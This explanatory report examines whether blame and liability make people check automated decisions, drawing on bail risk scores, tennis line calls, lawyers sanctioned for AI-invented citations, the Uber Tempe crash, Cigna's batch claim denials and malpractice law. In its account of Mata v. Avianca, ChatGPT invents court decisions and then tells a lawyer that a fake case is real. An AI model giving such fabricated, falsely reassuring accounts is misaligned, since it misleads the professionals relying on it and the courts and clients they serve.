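Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants over the same months. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a local crime wave, does not affect the result. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the group with the new recommendation, an increase of roughly 50 per cent on a base of 31 per cent.

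The second method, difference-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants near the border between 13 and 14 points, who are nearly alike. After the reform, those just below the border were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because defendants below the border also had a milder risk label and fewer felony convictions. Those differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

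Both figures are upper bounds, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have changed their decisions because they were learning the risk level for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent, for these marginal cases.

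This range depends heavily on the 80 per cent estimate, which comes from less than three months of data before the reform. If judges had used the label in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a range that includes zero.

Albright's other check is more convincing. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero, with no previous convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges could see without a label that these people were low risk, yet their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

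### New information or less blame

Albright tests two explanations of how recommendations affect judges. If they work only by informing judges about risk, Kentucky's recommendation should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level. If they also reduce the blame for a release that goes wrong, judges should have become more lenient wherever the recommendation applied.

Her model of the second explanation is short. Let m be the chance that a defendant will misbehave if the judge doesn't ask for money, and B the blame she will then receive. Let d be the chance that money bail will keep him in jail, and D what jailing him costs her in criticism. She sets money bail when

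m × B > d × D.

Suppose d is 0.5, D is 2 and B is 10. The judge then demands money from anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving. If the recommendation halves B, because she can point to the legislature, her threshold rises to 20 per cent, and she becomes more lenient even though she thinks each defendant is as dangerous as before.

The data count against the theory that recommendations only inform. They fit the blame theory, but Albright didn't measure blame, and other explanations fit too. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow a default than to give a reason for departing from it. The April 2025 version of the paper attributes the effect to lower "liability", used there to mean blame rather than a legal duty to pay. In her current abstract, Albright writes only that recommendations change "the cost of certain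 decisions", which is a safer description of her findings.

Even after the reform, judges still required money bail from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended otherwise. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, since some defendants who avoided money bail after the reform would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

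David Hausman studied a change in the opposite direction at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which decides whether to detain migrants. According to Albright, Hausman found in 2024 that release rates fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so his study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Scores as cover

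Judges describe using risk scores to protect themselves. In Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), 27 judges in four large American courts explained how they used the scores. One said her worst nightmare was releasing someone who then hurt somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might put them in the next day's paper. Another judge admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

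Judges cited the score when it helped them and dismissed it otherwise. In hearings that Esthappan observed, they typically opened by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan concludes that judges run a political risk when they release someone against the score's recommendation, but not when they are harsher than the score.

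The interviews and Albright's model together suggest the following pattern of blame.

| Score favours | Judge decides to | What the public may see | Blame for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | A later crime | Shared with the score |
| Release | Detain | Nothing | Almost none |
| Detain | Release | A later crime | Hers alone, and worse for ignoring a warning |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing | Almost none |

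A judge who cares only about avoiding blame would always detain. A risk score can lower her risk of being blamed for a release, as it seems to have done in Kentucky, or raise it, but it never makes detention risky. The interviews show how judges explain their decisions, but they don't measure how often blame changes a decision. Judges also had other reasons to rely on scores. One said that scores were most useful when he had no time to read the file. In that case, workload rather than fear of blame made the oversight perfunctory.

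### Judges before an election

If blame matters, judges should behave differently when they are about to face voters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared bail judges facing competitive partisan elections with colleagues who did not face them. Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to normal. Rates of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) hardly changed. The researchers conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

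Temporarily raising the stakes for judges therefore changed their decisions. They moved towards the decision that couldn't embarrass them, but there is no sign that they became better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

The finding on misconduct is weaker evidence than it may seem. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the 38,953 cases that Angelova and colleagues studied. Suppose the election led judges to detain an extra 10 per cent of the people in that fifth, and 30 per cent of those extra detainees would have misbehaved if released. Misconduct across all cases would then fall by only 0.6 percentage points, which a study with 17 judges up for re-election could easily miss. The extra detentions may therefore have prevented some crimes, but on these assumptions 70 per cent of the extra people detained would have caused no trouble.

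### When judges override the algorithm

Pressure to follow a score might still be useful if judges are bad at overriding it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that no judge scored badly merely for being lenient. To do this, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. The behavior of the people those judges released is therefore a fairly good guide to how everyone below that score would have behaved, and the researchers extrapolated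 from it.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among the people they released by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm apparently did so by making good use of facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, addiction or finances.

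Discouraging every override would therefore make most of these judges more accurate, but it would also stop the few who improve on the algorithm from doing so. Public blame, however, doesn't discourage every override, because only lenient ones can lead to a news story. The rates above imply roughly nine lenient overrides and ten harsh ones in every 100 cases.

Fear of such a story may also explain some of the bad decisions. The weaker judges became harsher toward other defendants after hearing the case of someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, includes a chart showing that their release rate dropped by about 12 percentage points. The better judges barely reacted. If both groups faced similar public pressure, fear of blame can't be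 the whole explanation, and some judges must be better than others at ignoring an irrelevant case.

### Tennis umpires and the more embarrassing mistake

Researchers can't directly observe one of the two errors in bail decisions, but they can observe both in tennis. From 2006, professional tournaments let players challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check it on a big screen. Although the machine oversees the human in this case, the change shows what happens when some of a person's mistakes become more embarrassing than others.

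If a tennis line judge wrongly calls a ball "in", correcting the call usually decides who won the point. If she wrongly calls it "out", she has already stopped play, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which invites an argument. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. They could check every call because some tournaments had Hawk-Eye recording where balls landed before challenges began.

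For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. In signal detection terms, the officials mainly shifted their threshold away from mistaken "out" calls, the more awkward error. Across all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The officials therefore hadn't clearly become more accurate, but they also hadn't become careless in the expectation that Hawk-Eye would correct them.

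Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, and the earlier matches come from only seven events, so other differences could explain part of the change. But Almog and colleagues also found that, within matches, officials who had just been publicly reversed leaned away from the same mistake on their next close calls, and did so more strongly if the mistake was a wrong "out" call.

### Equal blame for agreeing and disagreeing

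These studies suggest that the size of an overseer's stake matters less than whether she risks as much by agreeing with the machine as by disagreeing with it. The signal detection rule for rare targets implies this for an overseer who considers only blame, because her threshold depends on the ratio between the two penalties, not their size.

If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times the penalty for a mistaken approval, a judge overrides only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that the machine is wrong. That threshold stays the same if both penalties become ten times larger, but falls to 50 per cent if they are made equal.

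A larger penalty can still get an overseer to check, but she loses less by missing an error if agreeing with the machine partly excuses her. In the effort model, a $2 check on an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time required a stake of $50. If her employer forgives three-quarters of the penalty whenever she agreed with the machine, the nominal penalty has to be $200.

Treating missed errors and needless overrides equally means penalizing each in proportion to the harm it does. Both mistakes must also be about equally likely to be discovered. Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made disagreeing slightly more trouble than agreeing. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, whether or not they followed the recommendation.

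It is unclear how well this carries over to current AI. Kentucky's recommendation had the authority of a statute, which few AI systems have, so it may have protected judges who followed it from blame unusually well. On the other hand, a judge can see what a 12-question checklist leaves out, and an overseer may find it harder to explain why she rejected a fluent, detailed recommendation from a modern model.

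Equal blame is also easier to arrange in some jobs than in others. A bank can recheck random samples of the files where its reviewer agreed with the model and the files where she disagreed, and look for debts that belong to someone else. A court can't check whether a jailed defendant would have returned for his trial. The method of Angelova and colleagues can estimate this for defendants as a group, but it is too imprecise to measure how well most individual judges are doing.

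## Lawyers, drivers and reviewers blamed for unchecked automation

A lawyer's citations are far easier to check than a bail judge's predictions. A brief gives the name and place of publication of each earlier court decision it relies on, so anyone can check in about a minute whether the decision exists. The lawyer who signs the brief is personally responsible for it and risks her money, her reputation and ultimately her licence. If liability can make people check an AI's output, it should make lawyers check their citations.

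### Fines for invented cases

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court filing to first make a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. The first famous AI case under the rule was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited decisions it had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings.

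The largest American penalty in the database so far comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 cases that did not exist and contained eight fabricated quotations. The penalty totals $110,204, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide to the court orders by the legal-data company Vaquill. It consists of a $15,500 fine, set at $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each quotation, and $94,704 for the opponents' legal fees. The lead lawyer owes the fine and 85 per cent of the fees, and the local lawyer who sponsored him owes the rest. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, for which they had sought $12 million. By June 2026 the lead lawyer had not paid the fine, and in July he asked the court to drop the sanctions,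 saying he had never used AI.

Oregon's Court of Appeals set the fines of $500 and $1,000, and the federal judge explained why he went beyond them. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer might decide that a known price was worth paying. The effort model supports his reasoning. Suppose looking up a citation costs a lawyer $5 of her time, and the AI invents one citation in 100. A $500 fine then makes checking worthwhile only if courts catch every fake. The full Couvrette penalty comes to about $4,800 for each invented case or quotation, which would make checking worthwhile if courts caught slightly more than one fake in ten.

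Federal appeals courts sanctioned several lawyers in 2026, mostly for smaller sums. In February the Tenth Circuit fined a lawyer $1,000 and reported her to the disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Nine days later, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Chief Judge Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026) puts the Sixth Circuit's March penalty at $30,000, while Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts it above $100,000, perhaps because Dinsmore, a law firm, counted the opponents' fees. In June, Sawicki's *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT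 Misuse* (2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit had fined a lawyer $5,000.

Suspension can cost a lawyer far more than these fines. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit barred two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. It also fined them $2,500 each, according to the blog post *Bloomberg Law has Ninth Circuit Warns of AI Hallucinated Briefs* (2026). Five days later, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had submitted fabricated citations, and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

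Much of the penalty in these cases was for what the lawyers did after someone noticed the errors. The Ninth Circuit suspended its two lawyers mainly because they had repeatedly denied using AI and blamed typing errors, and it wrote that an early confession might have earned them a lighter penalty. In another Oregon case, a firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations satisfied the court with voluntary remedies, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Leniency for honesty is sensible, but a lawyer who intends to own up if caught then has rather little to lose by not checking.

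Some careless lawyers escape sanctions. Judges in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, can impose Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative only for bad faith. A lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, filed three fake citations that Cohen had sent him. The judge did not sanction the lawyer in 2024 because he found extreme carelessness at most. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes judging every lawyer by what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Rule 11 also lets lawyers avoid sanctions by withdrawing or correcting a filing within 21 days, and the paper proposes removing that protection for AI-invented material.

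### What a rising count can show

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two-thirds are American. Vaquill counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed on 10 October.

Judges and scholars often take the growing number of cases as proof that sanctions don't deter lawyers. The Fifth Circuit once considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that its existing rules were enough of a deterrent. By February 2026 the database contained 239 cases of invented material from American lawyers, and Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Rodriguez uses similar evidence to argue that the sanctions have failed.

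The count can't establish that, because lawyers' use of AI was growing too. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private firms used generative AI at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites another in which the share of summer associates using AI rose from 80 to 96 per cent in a year. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, and people now send Charlotin examples. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 100,000 the next, and courts found fakes in 100 and then in 300, the count would triple while the share of bad briefs fell from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Nobody counts the briefs that a lawyer checked and corrected before filing, so the real share is unknown.

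Charlotin's database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 for the fourth by late November. He credits the fall mainly to better AI tools, not fear of sanctions. The real fall may also be smaller, because cases reach the database late. About 1,630 of the cases now listed date from before 17 May, assuming the second-quarter cases were spread evenly, but the database contained only 1,455 on that date.

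No published study seems to have estimated how much these sanctions deter. A good one would check random samples of briefs from before and after a court adopted a tariff like Oregon's, and compare them with briefs from a state without one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) has already audited citations in science, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and finding at least 146,932 invented ones in 2025. Because the audit covered real references as well as invented ones, it could measure the rate of invented references, which rose sharply after AI writing tools became common.

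### Who files unchecked citations

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 per cent were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Solo lawyers have no employer to pay a fine for them, so they carry about as much personal liability as any overseer of AI. They also have heavy caseloads and nobody else to check their citations. But Pfefferkorn did not compare these figures with small firms' share of all court filings, so they don't show that small firms are more careless. Large firms may also settle such problems before a judge writes about them.

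People who represent themselves account for most of the cases in the American data. In Britain, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* attributes 64 per cent of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to them and 18 per cent to lawyers. Lawyers may check more because they could lose their licences, but their legal training and paid research databases could also explain their smaller share. Lee warns that his figures don't establish comparative error rates.

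The lawyers who got caught often didn't know they needed to check or had left the work to someone else. In *Mata*, one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. That check had almost no chance of catching the error. Knowing that the AI could invent cases would have helped him more than a larger fine. By 2026 few lawyers could claim not to know this.

Delegation is harder to fix. The firm in *LNU v. Blanche* banned generative AI and had law graduates without licences write its legal arguments. One lawyer signed the brief, another argued the appeal, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The two told the court that they didn't normally vet the writers' citations. The local lawyer in *Couvrette* had left all the briefing to the lead lawyer. In both cases, lawyers whose licences were at stake had arranged not to do the checking. The Ninth Circuit ruled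 in *LNU* that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing, however the draft was produced. Its earlier threat to suspend or disbar the two lawyers had already worked as the threat of a sanction on the signer is supposed to. They responded by reporting that their firm had hired a licensed lawyer to read the writers' future briefs.

Courts have begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' briefs too. According to the ABA Journal, the Seventh Circuit and a federal court in Mississippi have faulted lawyers for missing fake citations in an opponent's brief. Judges have also missed them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* mentions two judges whom the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised for publishing faulty rulings.

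Checking that a cited case exists may soon matter less. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes fabrications, such as a case that doesn't exist, from inaccuracies, such as a real case that doesn't support the argument. It considers inaccuracies more dangerous in the long run because they are harder to notice. To find one, a lawyer has to read the decision, which might take half an hour instead of the minute needed to confirm that the case exists, so she needs to have more at stake for the check to be worth her time. A court will also find it harder to tell an AI's misreading from an honest but poor argument, so she is less likely to be penalized for missing one.

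### The safety driver in Tempe

Unlike lawyers, who can put a brief aside and check it when they are fresh, Rafaela Vasquez had to check a car's decisions while it drove. She worked for Uber in Arizona as the safety driver of a Volvo fitted with the company's experimental driving system. Her job was to watch the road and the system, take over if something went wrong, and record events of interest on a tablet.

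On the night of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

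Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television talent show, and estimated that she had looked down for nearly a third of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone. The investigators concluded that her personal phone had visually distracted her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

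The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The investigators also faulted Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk.

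In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber did settle with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state.

### The moral crumple zone

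In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that a human operator can protect a technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She developed the idea from older accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In the Air France case, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic at night. The crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the crew's mistakes, although automation had shaped both the emergency and their skills.

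Vasquez fits this description in some ways. Prosecutors convicted her, while the company that removed her colleague, disabled the emergency braking and ignored the camera footage faced no charge. But the term applies to people who barely controlled the system, and Vasquez could brake. Tempe police said the crash would have been entirely avoidable if she had been watching. She had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and she could have had epistemic access by looking at the road.

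She lacked help with self-control. Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did nearly all the driving, which people are bad at. That makes her lapse more predictable, but she was still to blame, since people with tedious jobs can usually stay off their phones. The better criticism of the outcome is that the law punished her but not Uber, which was also responsible and could have prevented such lapses across its whole fleet.

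Her case also shows how little a threat can do when it seems remote. Taking her eyes off the road already put Vasquez at risk of going to prison, losing her job and living with having killed someone. She probably didn't expect any of it to happen that night. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves in the previous 18 months, and in nearly all of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. But she had reason to know the system was far from perfect. The *New York Times* reported that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona.

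After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a system that detects inattentive drivers in real time. Such a system lets a company respond to every long glance at a phone, including the many that cause no death and so never reach a prosecutor. Britain's rule shielding the user-in-charge would not have covered someone in Vasquez's position, because it applies to cars that regulators have authorised to drive themselves, and Uber's safety plan depended on her watching the road.

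### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Some reviewers approve so many routine decisions that nobody could expect them to examine each one. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

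At that average, the 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of almost 80 doctors for two months, and no penalty on an individual doctor could have provided the additional hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also said that nobody went without care because of the review, which took place after treatment. These points are fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna denied could still receive the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI also has little bearing on the responsibility of a doctor who signs its output unread.

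For cheap tests, a doctor's careful review may cost more than the harm it prevents. If the review costs $12, a wrongful denial costs the patient $100, and one denial in ten is wrong, the review prevents at most $10 of harm on average. An insurer could reasonably respond by paying the doubtful claims or by letting software deny them openly. Having a doctor sign as though she had exercised medical judgment is harder to defend, because a patient who believes that a doctor examined his claim is less likely to contest it. ProPublica reported that Cigna had expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so few wrongful denials would have come back to the doctor who signed them.

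Patients sued Cigna in several federal courts. In March 2025, a judge in California allowed part of one proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to proceed. The case depends partly on whether the company followed insurance plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. The defendants are companies, not the doctors who signed the denials.

In a 2024 ProPublica report, Debby Day, a doctor who had handled other kinds of cases at Cigna, said that managers ranked doctors by how fast they worked and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna said that it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently and did not let them rubber-stamp denials.

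### The robo-signers

Mortgage companies had run a similar process without AI. To repossess a home in many American states, a lender must give the court a sworn statement of what the borrower owes, signed by someone who claims personal knowledge of the records. After the housing crash, lenders needed huge numbers of these statements. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts in them. He had about a minute for each. When such testimony became widely known in 2010, several large lenders suspended foreclosures, and people like Stephan became known as robo-signers.

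These signers faced a more serious threat than Cigna's doctors, because knowingly swearing a false statement can be a crime. A signer who swore that she knew the facts without having looked at them had made a false statement even if the figures were correct. In the effort model, a penalty for missing an error becomes a weaker incentive as errors become rarer, but a penalty for claiming a check that never took place does not. In principle, then, the signers had a strong incentive to read before signing.

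It failed because signers faced immediate pressure from their employer and only a remote threat of prosecution. Suppose a signer needs ten minutes to read a file properly and her quota allows only one minute. If she reads everything, she completes a tenth of her quota and soon loses her job, which costs her $20,000 in pay before she finds another. If she signs unread files for a year, she risks a prosecution that would cost her the equivalent of $1 million in earnings, legal fees and liberty. Reading the files is better for her only if the chance of prosecution exceeds 2 per cent a year. That chance was probably much lower until borrowers' lawyers started questioning signers under oath.

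Even a higher chance of prosecution would mostly have led signers to quit, unless lenders also cut the quotas. The heaviest consequences eventually fell on people and companies that could cut the quotas. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013 for a scheme in which her staff forged signatures on mortgage papers. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over foreclosure abuses. The settlement required the companies to ensure that anyone who signed a sworn statement had reviewed the records, and it appointed an independent monitor to check compliance.

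### Why laws keep adding a nominal human

Legislators often respond to a failure of automation by requiring a person to take part. After the Cigna report, California passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It forbids health insurers to let AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary and reserves that decision for a qualified clinician. Cigna's doctors had also signed their denials, but the act requires more than a signature. Insurers must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, though the act doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload.

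In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that policymakers wrongly assume that because people and machines are good at different things, combining them will produce the best of both. The combination can have its own weaknesses, such as a reviewer who trusts the machine too much or has to take over with too little warning. They also point out that laws rarely specify what the person is for. A human might be there to correct errors, explain a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility if something goes wrong. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds can only take responsibility, and a company can meet a vague legal requirement by hiring her for that.

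In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that these policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human safeguard, and that they shift blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

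Some laws also give companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. EU data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company may try to avoid the restriction by having a person sign off on them. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

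Despite the evidence against nominal review, requiring a signature is sometimes useful. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a cited case exists, and a firm that fears a sanction can have somebody do it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to decide what role the person should have and then regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it, as they do for railways and nuclear plants. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to submit for public review a justification for using the algorithm and evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works.

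An insurer could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by planting wrongful denials among the claims its doctors review and counting how many they catch. Doctors who review 50 claims in ten seconds would presumably catch almost none.

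## Doctors and malpractice liability

Patients harmed by careless treatment can sue the doctor who treated them personally, a threat that doctors who sign an insurer's denials mostly don't face. American states have changed the rules for these lawsuits many times since the 1970s. Each change has let researchers see whether doctors with more at stake take more care, and no other profession offers as much evidence on the question.

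### What a lawsuit costs the doctor

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must show that the doctor's work fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. For much of the twentieth century, American courts based the standard on custom, meaning what doctors in good standing ordinarily did. *Regarded as Competent* describes how courts gradually moved away from custom. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, now defines the standard as the care that similar doctors regard as competent, and treats custom as evidence of it. English law also compares the doctor with an ordinary skilled colleague. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that a doctor who makes the wrong choice is liable only if the choice was unreasonable.

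Most malpractice claims against doctors fail. gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022) summarises a review by David Studdert and Mark Hall, who reported that about a third of claims end in a paid settlement and fewer than one in 20 reach a verdict. Patients lose about 80 per cent of trials. The number of paid claims against doctors had fallen by 75 per cent in 20 years.

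Most negligent injuries never lead to a malpractice claim. In 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues matched New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent injuries had produced one. The claims patients do bring are only a rough guide to who was careless. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* points out that many invalid claims succeed, and that payments may depend more on the severity of the injury than on the quality of care.

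When a patient does win, the doctor's insurer usually pays. Premiums depend mainly on specialty and location and seldom on the doctor's own record, so a careless surgeon may pay about the same as a careful one. The doctor still goes through years of distressing litigation. Any payment is also recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before letting a doctor practise.

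Suppose a careless mistake does $500,000 of harm and 2 per cent of such mistakes lead to a claim. If insurance covers the damages and the doctor would pay $50,000 to avoid the other burdens of a claim, the mistake costs her $1,000 on average. A check that prevents one such mistake in every 10,000 patients is then worth $50 per patient to the people she treats and 10 cents per patient to her.

Doctors have reasons besides liability to check, above all that they don't want to hurt anyone. They had those reasons before any lawsuit, much as the airline pilots in the simulator experiments already had a licence to protect, so liability may add little.

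### Patients who could not sue

Defensive medicine means ordering a test or treatment, or refusing a risky patient or procedure, mainly to avoid legal blame. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists in high-risk fields in 2003, and 93 per cent said they practised it.

A survey can't show what those doctors would have done without the threat of a lawsuit, but Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a setting that comes close. From 2003 to 2013, the period they studied, active-duty US service members could not sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base. They could sue over negligent care at a civilian hospital, and their families and military retirees could sue in either place.

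Frakes and Gruber used difference-in-differences, the method Albright applied in Kentucky. They measured how service members' care differed on and off base, then compared that difference with the one for patients who could always sue. They also studied closures of military base hospitals, which moved some service members to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who couldn't sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care. The difference was concentrated in diagnosis, where they had 22 per cent less testing. Their death and readmission rates showed no sign of worse outcomes.

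The threat of a lawsuit seems to make doctors check more, but the extra checks didn't produce any benefit that the researchers could detect. The effort model suggests this is because doctors would have tested the patients they were worried about anyway, so the extra tests probably went to people who were unlikely to be ill.

The evidence on harm has limits. In Frakes and Gruber's data on roughly 2.45 million hospital stays, fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days. Deaths within 90 days would not reflect a missed diagnosis that took years to cause harm. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most, and more of their doctors are on salary and so earn nothing extra for ordering a test.

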